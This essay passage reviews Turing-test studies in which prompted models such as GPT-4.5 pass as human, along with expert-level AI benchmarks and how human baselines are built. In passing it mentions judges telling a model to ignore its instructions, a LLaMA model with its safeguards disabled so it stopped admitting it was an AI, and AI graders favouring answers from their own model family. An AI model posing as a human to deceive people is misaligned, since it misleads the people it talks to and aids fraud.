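If the judges had guessed at random, GPT-4.5 would have won about 127 games, with a typical variation of 8 either way. It won 58 more than that. The calculation assumes that the games are independent, which is reasonable because each judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona no more than once. The interval covers only sampling variation, and a different kind of judge might do better.

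A machine that wins 73% of the time is, strictly speaking, distinguishable from a person. Judges were picking up some difference between the witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen attribute this to judges comparing a witness with their own ideas of how people and AI behave, rather than with real people. A machine can fit a judge's idea of a person better than the average human does. People also differ in how human they seem to a stranger. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

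If that is right, the results could soon go out of date even if the models stayed the same, because lower-case slang will stop fooling people once they expect it from a chatbot.

### What decided the verdicts

Unlike Turing's imaginary interrogator, Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games, typically by asking about the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

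Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least effective ways to identify the model, perhaps because the training text contains many descriptions of love and of how the wind feels. Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a standard trick such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Few judges did this, so it's hard to know whether the tricks worked or whether the people who thought of them were better judges anyway.

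Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing the style of the writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some could only say that it felt right. Judges were most often right when their reasons concerned how directly a witness dealt with questions or what the witness didn't know. One judge identified the human because the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

That clue helps explain why an ignorant persona worked so well. The prompts for the 2024 two-party study had gone further. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that included the line "You're pretty bad at math".

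Some judges even picked ELIZA as the human because it didn't resemble a modern AI. Several said it seemed sarcastic, or that they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Its questions apparently sounded like those of a bored human to judges used to eager, polite assistants.

Jones and Bergen think the game has come to measure humanlikeness because machines have changed. In 1950, a machine would have given itself away mainly by its lack of intelligence, so testing whether it seemed human also indirectly tested whether it was intelligent. Machines have since become very good at the subjects Turing had in mind, and they now give themselves away by their manner or by knowing too much.

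### Did the models win by cheap tricks?

The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, thinks the result hardly matters. He had seen a similar claim in 2014, when the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed. They had treated Turing's prediction about the year 2000 as a pass mark. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd English and gaps in its knowledge, and it changed the subject or made a joke when it couldn't handle a question. Little came of it. Marcus sees GPT-4.5's slangy introvert persona as more of the same, and thinks the game tests human gullibility.

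He overstates a small difference when he adds that ChatGPT without the persona lost to ELIZA. GPT-4o won 27 of 125 games and ELIZA won 31 of 133, which is effectively a tie, though still a poor result for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 without the persona did better than ELIZA in both groups, but neither lead was large enough to rule out luck.

Jones and Bergen answer the charge of trickery by pointing to the three-party format, in which the model has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to convince the judge. They argue that superficial touches can't be enough to win, because the real person already has them, though a superficial slip might be enough to lose.

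This seems only half right. When both witnesses give sensible replies, judges may well have only style to go on, and style was the reason they gave most often. Students taking part for course credit may not be very determined judges either. GPT-4.5 had the same command of language under both prompts, but it won 36% of its games without the persona of a 19-year-old and 73% with it, so the persona's manner made a great difference. Manner alone doesn't get a program very far, though, since ELIZA has little else and won only 23%. To win 73%, GPT-4.5 also had to keep up the act whatever the judge typed, which is a real ability, though not the one Turing wanted to test.

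### Games without a clock

Marcus also complains that untrained judges and short games set the bar too low. He writes that being able to fool many people some of the time doesn't mean being able to fool a trained judge for hours. Temtsin and colleagues had similar doubts about the time limit and ran the game without one. They posted their first results in January 2025.

Researchers tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Judge and contestants sat in separate rooms, and the judge had two laptops, one for each contestant. After some practice with the software, the judge asked questions for as long as they liked, then stuck a note saying "HUMAN" on one laptop and "COMPUTER" on the other. Students of computer science and philosophy couldn't take part in these games, since Turing wanted judges who weren't experts.

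Temtsin and colleagues also played Turing's man-woman game, to find the mark that a machine has to reach on Copeland's reading. Hardly anybody had bothered to measure it. They played each version 37 times, with different people in every game:

| Pretender | Games in which the judge was right | Games in which the pretender won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man imitating a woman | 16 of 37 | 21 of 37 (57%) | 24 minutes |
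| GPT-4-Turbo imitating a human | 36 of 37 | 1 of 37 (3%) | 14 minutes |

With so few games, the men's true success rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 72%, so Turing's standard, as Copeland reads it, is hard to distinguish from the 50% that Jones and Bergen used. GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of both. Even if we generously credit it with one win in 37 games, its true success rate would be no more than about 14%.

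Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short games explain why other researchers got positive results. Only four of their own 74 games finished within five minutes. In a five-minute game, the judge also has to divide the time between two witnesses, and a machine can use up some of that time by writing long replies.

Their own data offer little support for this. They found that longer games did not lead to significantly more correct verdicts, and all four games that ended within five minutes produced a correct one. That may only mean that judges stop early when the answer is obvious, but it gives little reason to think they need 15 minutes to identify GPT-4-Turbo.

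Jones and Bergen's third experiment provides more direct evidence on the question. They had 205 people on Prolific play 396 games that lasted exactly 15 minutes, slightly longer than Temtsin's judges took on average. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%.

GPT-5's 59% win rate is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved on Prolific, but both the model and the time limit changed, so we can't tell which caused the difference. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison because they played both lengths on Prolific. In the longer games, LLaMa's win rate dropped from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be chance, but both win rates fell, and it would be surprising if tripling the time made no difference. Even with the extra time, people could not reliably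 pick out LLaMa or GPT-5.

Lack of time therefore can't be the main reason for the gap between 3% and 73%. The choice of model and prompt probably matters more. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student and to make human-style grammatical errors, but also to "answer in formal language" and to answer questions strictly. That is nearly the opposite of Jones and Bergen's persona, and close to how people expect an AI to sound. An earlier experiment with ChatGPT-4 had a similar result, with judges identifying it in nine of ten seven-minute games. Nobody has tested GPT-5 and its slang with the judges in Canterbury, so the effects of the model, the prompt and the more careful setting can't yet be separated.

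Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result might hold for other language models, and that the test may not be worth repeating for several more generations. GPT-5's record makes that hard to accept, at least for 15-minute games.

Jones and Bergen did not test the models against Marcus's trained judge. They found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them, but these were ordinary participants reporting their own knowledge and habits. The study recruited no specialists, offered no prizes for correct answers and gave judges no feedback to learn from. Jones and Bergen also say that games of an hour or more might be harder for the models. They found that several models, properly prompted, can pass with lay judges for up to 15 minutes, which is worrying for fraud but leaves Marcus's challenge open.

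### Imitation and performance in six tasks

All these experiments tested only text chat. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, covers six tasks. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems and ran 72,191 short tests on them, with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. They call the tests "Turing-like" because in most of them the judge sees an answer and says whether a human or a machine produced it, without being able to ask questions.

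Zhang and colleagues score each task by averaging the share of human answers that judges call human and the share of machine answers that judges call machine. They name this score imitation detectability. It is 1 if judges are always right and 0.5 if they can't tell the difference.

| Task | What the judge saw | Human answers called human | Machine answers called machine | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
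| Image captioning | a picture and a one-sentence description | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Word association | a cue word and a one-word response | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Conversation | a written exchange between two speakers | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Colour estimation | a picture and its supposed main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Object detection | a picture and three words for things in it | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
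| Attention prediction | a picture and a path of eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

The numbers are low partly because some tasks give judges little evidence. If the whole answer is the word "yellow", even a perfect judge would struggle. In the conversation task, judges who saw two people talking to each other labelled them human only 64% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a live game, in which the judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 together. Judges were right every time, but this is weak evidence because the machine was posing as a human in only seven of these games, and the games were very short. When they switched to a LLaMA model with its safeguards disabled, which stopped it from saying it was an AI, judges began to make mistakes, though fewer as the conversation went on.

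Some people do seem to be better judges than others. A group of 33 AI experts was more accurate than other people at recognising machine answers, though no better at recognising human ones. That gives Marcus some support. Judges who first practised with feedback improved only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

Simple computer programs were often better than human judges at telling machines from people. One program, trained on thousands of labelled captions, was right about 78% of the time without seeing the pictures, compared with about 57% for people. When trained on only 40 examples, it did worse than people. When two Blenderbot chatbots talked to each other, human judges labelled them human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did real people. But a program that looked at single sentences detected Blenderbot more easily than any of the other machines,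 because its sentences differed from human ones in ways that people didn't notice. This fits Jones and Bergen's view that a win reflects what judges expect, and it means that a machine can pass as human without behaving very much like one.

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that imitation ability "showed minimal correlation" with standard measures of performance. If that holds generally, a tester can't infer either one from the other. But their analysis covers only image captioning, because that is the task with well-established scores for quality. They compared each captioning system's detectability with its results on two of these scores, BLEU and CIDEr. BLEU counts the short runs of words that a caption shares with captions people wrote for the same picture, and CIDEr does something similar but gives more weight to distinctive words.

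Systems that wrote better captions were not consistently better at imitating people. GIT scored higher than BLIP on caption quality, but BLIP was the better imitator. Other pairs of systems differed in quality but were about equally easy to detect. This is surprising because both scores reward captions that resemble what people write. Evidently, a system can use the same words as people without sounding like a person.

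This is weak evidence about AI in general. There were only nine captioning systems, and with nine data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone unnoticed. Most of the 37 systems are also old. The first version of the study, by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), appeared in November 2022, and much of the comparison still uses systems from that year or earlier, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Later revisions added some newer systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and LLaMA 3.3. GPT-4o did all six tasks and had a detectability between 0.44 and 0.56, so judges were close to guessing on every task.

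Each captioning system from 2022 wrote in one style, so it made sense to ask how humanlike a given system was. A newer model's style depends on its prompt. For such models, Jones and Bergen's games are better evidence that how well a system imitates people can differ from how capable it is, even though the games didn't measure ability. With the basic prompt, judges mistook GPT-4o for a person about as often as they did ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA can't add two numbers.

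## What is expert-level performance, and how does testing for it differ from testing for imitation?

Edward Feigenbaum, the pioneer of expert systems, spent much of his career on programs that did one difficult thing very well. Expert systems solve problems in a single field, such as medicine or factory planning, using a large store of knowledge about it. NATO used one in its air operations centre during the Bosnian campaign. Feigenbaum acknowledged in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003) that none of these programs would pass Turing's test.

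He thought the test was partly at fault. Human intelligence has many dimensions, and Turing's judge has to combine them all into one verdict on whether a player is human. A machine that matched Einstein at physics but couldn't handle ordinary language would fail.

### Turing's game with specialists

Feigenbaum proposed a version of the game that tests depth of reasoning in one field at a time. The organisers choose three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a computer plays against a member of the US National Academies, which elect the country's leading scientists, engineers and doctors. The judge, another member from the same field, doesn't know which player is which, and sets problems and asks for explanations and theories. The organisers can repeat the game with different pairs of academicians, and can limit everyone to the field's jargon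 so that weak everyday English doesn't reveal which player is the computer. The computer passes if the judge in at least one field can't reliably tell it from the human.

As in Turing's test, the judge questions hidden players freely and then decides who is who, but the judge is no longer an average person and the players don't need to be able to converse about everything. An astrophysicist will notice a bad argument about dark matter that an average interrogator might find convincing, so fooling the astrophysicist is much better evidence of ability.

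But the target is still imitation, and the computer still passes when a judge fails to find a difference. The one-in-three rule makes this worse, because the computer passes if even one of the three judges can't reliably identify it. Suppose each judge plays ten games and counts as reliable only with nine or more correct verdicts, a score that guessing would produce about 1% of the time. A judge who can spot the computer three times out of four will reach that score only 24.4% of the time. The chance that three such judges all reach it is 0.244³, or about 1.5%, so the computer would almost certainly meet the challenge even though every judge usually recognises it.

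Feigenbaum himself wrote that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to tell from an academician, because it would offer sound solutions and theories that no human had yet reached. It would then fail the test for being better than the expert. We should expect this problem, which he called paradoxical, in any test that measures ability by resemblance. The judge could avoid it by asking whose astrophysics is better.

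### Which expert?

Testing for expert-level performance requires deciding which humans to compare the machine with. "Expert-level" could mean the level of a typical practitioner, the best one available, a team, or some percentile of the people who have the skill.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, used percentiles to build a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. On their scale, a system is "competent" at a task if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A system below the "competent" level is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better.

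The percentiles depend heavily on who counts as skilled. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would include every adult who is literate and fluent in English. Someone at the 90th percentile of that group can probably write a good letter but may never have written for a living. For surgery, presumably only surgeons would count, so someone at the 90th percentile would be a very good surgeon.

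Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Their rule requires it to outperform nine in ten people who can draw, which is a much higher standard.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a standard of breadth, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and storing new long-term memories, and each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories.

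Graders produce this score by checking which tasks a system can do, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. It is not a percentile, so 57% doesn't put GPT-5 ahead of 57% of adults. A score of 100% represents a somewhat idealised well-educated adult who has mastered all ten areas, so many real graduates would fall short. The standard is still one person, so it excludes the "superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people know between them. It also leaves out specialised professional know-how.

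The two standards can therefore disagree in either direction. A program that reads X-rays better than 99% of radiologists would rate as exceptional at that task on the percentile scale, but it would earn very few points on the scale Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A system that scored 100% on their scale might be worse at radiology than any practising radiologist.

Three members of the team behind the percentile scale later helped to write *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Its scale keeps percentiles but replaces the skilled adults with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. An average specialist would rank near the top of that sample on any task that depends on the speciality.

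How capable an AI system looks depends on the group it is compared with. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 78 out of 100 written cases. Doctors average 70 on the same cases, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. The public averages 20, with a standard deviation of 10. The system is one standard deviation above the average doctor, at about the doctors' 84th percentile, and 5.8 standard deviations above the public's average.

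| Meaning of "expert-level" | Score needed | Does 78 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical doctor (50th percentile) | 70 | yes |
| "Expert" on the 2023 scale (90th percentile of doctors) | about 80 | no |
| "Exceptional" on the 2023 scale (99th percentile of doctors) | about 89 | no |
| Best of 20 doctors tested | about 85 | no |
| Majority vote of five doctors | about 84 | no |
| 99th percentile of the public | about 43 | yes |

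The team's score comes from adding up the chances that three, four or all five doctors are right, if each is right 70% of the time:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

This assumes that the doctors make their mistakes independently. Real doctors tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so a real vote would help less. The best doctor's score is also an unreliable benchmark, because it rises with the number of doctors tested. The best of 100 would get about 90, even though doctors in general would be no better. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum because it's difficult to say how uncertain a maximum is.

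### Asking whose work is better

Unlike a diagnosis, a slide deck or a legal memo can't be checked against a right answer, but testers can ask a judge to compare a professional's work with a machine's. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this with tasks from 44 occupations, in sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks from their own work and supplied a finished product for each. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

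For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human's work with the models'. A grader saw the original request and any files that came with it, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took over an hour on average.

The arrangement closely resembles a three-party Turing test. But a machine can lose the imitation game through one revealing phrase, while a GDPval grader can be certain that a machine wrote the better report and still rank it first. The labels are removed only so that graders won't favour or penalise a report because a machine wrote it. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that this didn't work perfectly. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Style may also sway graders' judgments of quality.

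Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. That is a little further from parity than it looks, because the score counts ties as wins. If a model were exactly as good as the professionals and 10% of comparisons were ties, it would win 45% and lose 45%, for a score of 55%.

Of the earlier readings of "expert-level", GDPval is closest to the typical practitioner. If everyone's work were of constant quality, a model's chance of beating a randomly chosen professional would equal its percentile among them, so parity would put the model at the 50th percentile. But Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people with a record of promotion and recognition, so the median recruit is probably better than the median member of the occupation.

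Newer models would probably do better than 47.6%. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. Expert graders are expensive, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaces them with an AI judge. In a check of that method, three AI models agreed with one another in 72% to 77% of cases, about as often as Patwardhan and colleagues' human graders did (71%). But the AI models may share the same tastes, so their agreement doesn't establish that they would agree with the human graders. OpenAI's automated grader matched the experts' verdicts 66% of the time.

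### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses longer jobs. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some had taken more than 100 hours.

For each project, three evaluators read the client's brief and compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. They know which is which, because the freelancer's work is the reference. Each evaluator decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as doing the job at least as well, and the majority decision stands. The AI's automation rate is the share of projects it completes to this standard.

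In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six projects. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

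The 41.3% is a success rate, and it doesn't mean the model is better than 41% of freelancers. The model could be excellent at one kind of work and useless at another. No single freelancer would do well on the whole index either, since the projects cover 23 categories of work. Each comparison is with one professional, but a score of 100% would require professional skills in all 23 categories.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Nearly every project failed, so agreement this high could arise by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 0.975² + 0.025², or 95%, of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the machines' work improves. With an acceptance rate of 41.3%, evaluators judging at random would agree only 52% of the time, so agreement near 94% would now be strong evidence that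 they were applying a common standard.

Hayes and Ford's objection to tests that look for no difference also applies here, in a weaker form. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both count a machine's work as a success if it is judged as good as the human's, so a grader who overlooks a flaw helps the machine. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on projects that had taken freelancers an average of 28.9 hours. To catch overlooked flaws, Mazeika and colleagues audited every AI product that evaluators had marked as a success. The imitation game allows no comparable check, because a machine's answer has no fault for an audit to find other than having come from a machine.

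### Games that ordinary people can solve

Professional work should be compared with that of experts, but on some tasks a comparison with non-experts is more informative. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games played on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that specialised knowledge wouldn't help.

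The foundation tested candidate games on members of the public in San Francisco, ten for each game. It paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people solved each one. Many games had six or more solvers, but the 100% figure combines the successes of different people, like taking the best result from 20 doctors, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve every game.

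Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level of a game, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses someone near the middle as the baseline. If that person took h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is:

(h / a)²

A model earns a limited bonus for beating the baseline, but its total can't exceed 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model that needs twice as many actions as the person keeps a quarter of the credit. One that needs five times as many keeps 4%, and the testers stop the run at that point. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished just the first level of every such game, at the slowest permitted pace, would score about 0.3%.

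The models of March 2026 did about that well. None reached 1%, even though models from the previous autumn were already close to matching professionals on GDPval. By November the scores were very different:

| Date | Model | Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | no harness | 0.5% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | no harness | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | no harness | 0.2% |
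| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 79% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines, among other things, what the model can remember from one turn to the next. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter is a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores for the Standard harness in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports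 GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% and a score of 72.56% for Tufa Labs, the winner of the foundation's competition. Tufa Labs' score isn't comparable with the others because competitors' programs have to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours, and their makers can design them specially for these games.

Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, a gap Constantin (2026) highlights in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. But the title overstates the harness's role, because the model had already scored 62.7% without OpenAI's harness, when the best score six months earlier was 0.5%. Some of the rise from 0.5% may come from the Standard harness, since the foundation used none in March. However, the March models could still keep notes, because the testers passed each of a model's replies on to its next turn.

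It is harder to settle which set-up gives the fairer comparison with people. The foundation worried that a harness could contain its designers' solutions. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University. On another game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness. The Duke researchers' ideas evidently suited only the first game, and a score that depends on such ideas partly measures the researchers' work.

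A harness can also just remove a handicap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. Neither setting gives hints about how to play. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so a model that can't is not really taking the same test. If the Provider Adapter does no more than this, its 100% is the better comparison with a human.

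Either way, 100% is a higher standard than an ordinary person's performance, because the baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed to complete it, while a person who fails a level scores zero on it. A typical member of the public would get stuck in some of the games and score lower than GPT-6.2 Astra did.

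## How is an expert baseline built, and what makes it misleading?

Showing that a model outperforms experts requires testing the experts too, and that test can go wrong in as many ways as the test of the model. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that human baselines need much more care than they usually get. They reviewed earlier research on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, the study of what makes a test sound, and recommended how to design, carry out and report a baseline. They turned the recommendations into a checklist and used it to examine 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. They concluded that the baselines' methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support developers' frequent claims that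 their models are "super-human".

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks in which models answer questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one paper stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave their screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the researchers may have tested people carefully, but readers can't check.

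An error that lowers the experts' score makes the model look more capable than it is. On most tests this favors the developer, but on a test of a dangerous capability it exaggerates the risk, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. An error that raises the experts' score could make a dangerous model seem harmless.

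### Finding the right people

Testers must first decide who counts as an expert on their test. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, required a PhD in a field such as molecular or computational biology, or equivalent industry experience, along with at least a year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming. A distinguished biologist who couldn't program might have failed for reasons unrelated to biology, which would have favoured the models.

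A very selective definition of "expert" favours the humans. *TasteVal* (2026) measures judgment in planning and interpreting experiments, and its 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A model that loses to them might still be better than most researchers.

Even when "expert" is well defined, the people recruited may not be representative. Leading specialists usually have good jobs and little need for a tester's fee, so those who volunteer may be weaker than the field's experts as a whole, which favours the model. If they all come from one research group, they may also share the same gaps in knowledge.

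Testing more people doesn't correct a biased sample. *PICon* (2026), a test of how consistently AI personas answer questions, recruited 63 people by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. Recruitment ran in five waves and stopped when a new wave no longer changed the averages significantly. But each comparison was between the whole group and the same group without its newest members, so the averages were bound to be similar. Friends of friends also tend to resemble one another, so their average can stabilise at a figure that is wrong for everybody else. *PICon* acknowledges that this limits how representative the baseline is, but the error could favour either the AI personas or the humans.

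Screening removes people who lack the qualifications or aren't trying. *ABC-Bench* checked résumés. Lay baselines usually need checks on attention. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) added decoys to its multiple-choice questions, which can have several right answers, so a question with four real options might have eleven in total. It discarded 7.1% of submissions because they included a decoy, took less than a minute or broke the rules on looking things up. A person who clicks one of eleven options at random still avoids the seven decoys 36% of the time. If random clicking accounted for all the discards, about another 4% of submissions would have been random clicks that slipped through. Weak screening favours the model because random answers lower the human score. Dropping people simply for scoring badly raises the human score too far, because those who remain are better than the population.

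Experts also need time to prepare. Developers try out prompts and software until a model performs well, so an expert who first sees the test format during the test is at a disadvantage. *TasteVal* paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field and writing a short literature review. It told them only in outline what problem they would be solving, to avoid giving them an unfair advantage.

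### Pay, time and tools

Pay affects how hard people try. *ABC-Bench* paid experts $200 for each finished task and allowed up to five hours. An expert who used all five hours earned $40 an hour, while one who finished in one hour earned $200, so the fee rewarded speed more than accuracy. McCaslin and colleagues suggest rewarding high scores instead, since poorly motivated people set an artificially low baseline.

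Giving people too little time also favours the model. Kang and colleagues had 100 people answer questions about pictures online. Each picture either appeared for 80 milliseconds or stayed for as long as the person wanted, and people saw the question either before the picture or only after it. Accuracy was 67% when people got a glimpse and saw the question afterwards, but 81% when they read the question first and took their time. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the lower human score and only six beat the higher one. An expert baseline would not use an 80-millisecond glimpse, but the experiment shows how much human scores can depend on conditions that most papers don't report.

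Giving people and models equal time isn't entirely fair either. A model can read far more and try many more approaches in the five hours that a biologist has for an *ABC-Bench* task. Whether that is an unfair advantage depends on what the comparison is meant to show. A researcher comparing scientific judgment would care how the model used its five hours, but an employer might not.

People should also have the tools they normally work with. Taking away a chemist's reference books or a programmer's search engine favours the model. AI tools are harder to deal with, because a baseline from people who rely on AI no longer measures what people can do on their own. In *TasteVal*, the human experts and the models under test all used Claude Opus 4.8 to write code, so slow typing didn't count against a person with good ideas. The humans weren't allowed to use AI to plan experiments or interpret results.

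A human baseline can be misleadingly low if participants lack a basic tool, such as a way to zoom in on a picture. The V\* paper reported human accuracy of 98.95% on its benchmark, which tests whether small details can be found in large pictures. Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6% on a sample of the questions, even with unlimited time and only two possible answers. They saw the pictures at a fixed size, and some of the details may have been too small to see. On one question, 13 of 14 models of the main type tested were right, compared with at most two in five people. The models' lead on questions like this may be due to participants being unable to zoom in.

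### The same test, marked blind

People and models should answer the same questions in the same format, with the same instructions and background material. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, does this well. Both the models and the human experts attempted each question twice, the second time with background knowledge that the testers supplied.

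The answer format alone can greatly affect accuracy. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, restoring the original answer options (up to five, instead of two) lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points. Comparing people on one version with models on the other would therefore be nearly worthless.

Mismatches like this also occur in safety tests. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on chemical and biological tests without any human scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores from other publications. Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. But on one of the six, about laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the experts had to find every correct option while Gemini had to pick only one, which favoured Gemini. Reed and colleagues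 also report that OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version of that test, but 35% and 44% respectively on the harder version, which had a slightly different set of questions, so the easier format had hidden a real difference between the models.

Written answers need graders, who may be harsher or kinder to work they believe a machine produced. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose whether graders knew whose work they were marking, how many graders marked each answer and how often they agreed. They also cite research in which AI graders recognised answers by models of their own family and gave them higher marks.

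### Ten experts and a model at 48%

Even a baseline with none of these faults is uncertain, because another group of experts would have scored differently. Suppose ten experts take a test and average 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A model scores 48%. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' average is:

- standard error = 15 / √10 ≈ 4.7
- margin = 2.26 × 4.7 ≈ 10.7
- interval = 40 ± 10.7, or about 29% to 51%

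The multiplier is 2.26 rather than the usual 1.96 because ten people give only a rough idea of how much experts vary. The model's 48% lies inside the interval, so we can't conclude from this test that the model beats the average expert, or that the two are equal. If the true gap is eight points, a tester would need about 30 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. McCaslin and colleagues, citing Wei and colleagues, recommend doing a calculation like this before recruiting anyone.

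The model's score is uncertain too. On a test of 50 questions, a score of 48% has a standard error of about 7 points. If the model and the experts find the same questions hard, some of that error will cancel out when their scores are compared, but not all of it.

The interval is for the average score, and individual experts' scores vary much more. If the true average is 40% and scores follow a bell curve, a model at 48% would outscore about 70% of experts. The model would then be better than the average expert and better than most experts, but ten experts are too few to establish either claim.

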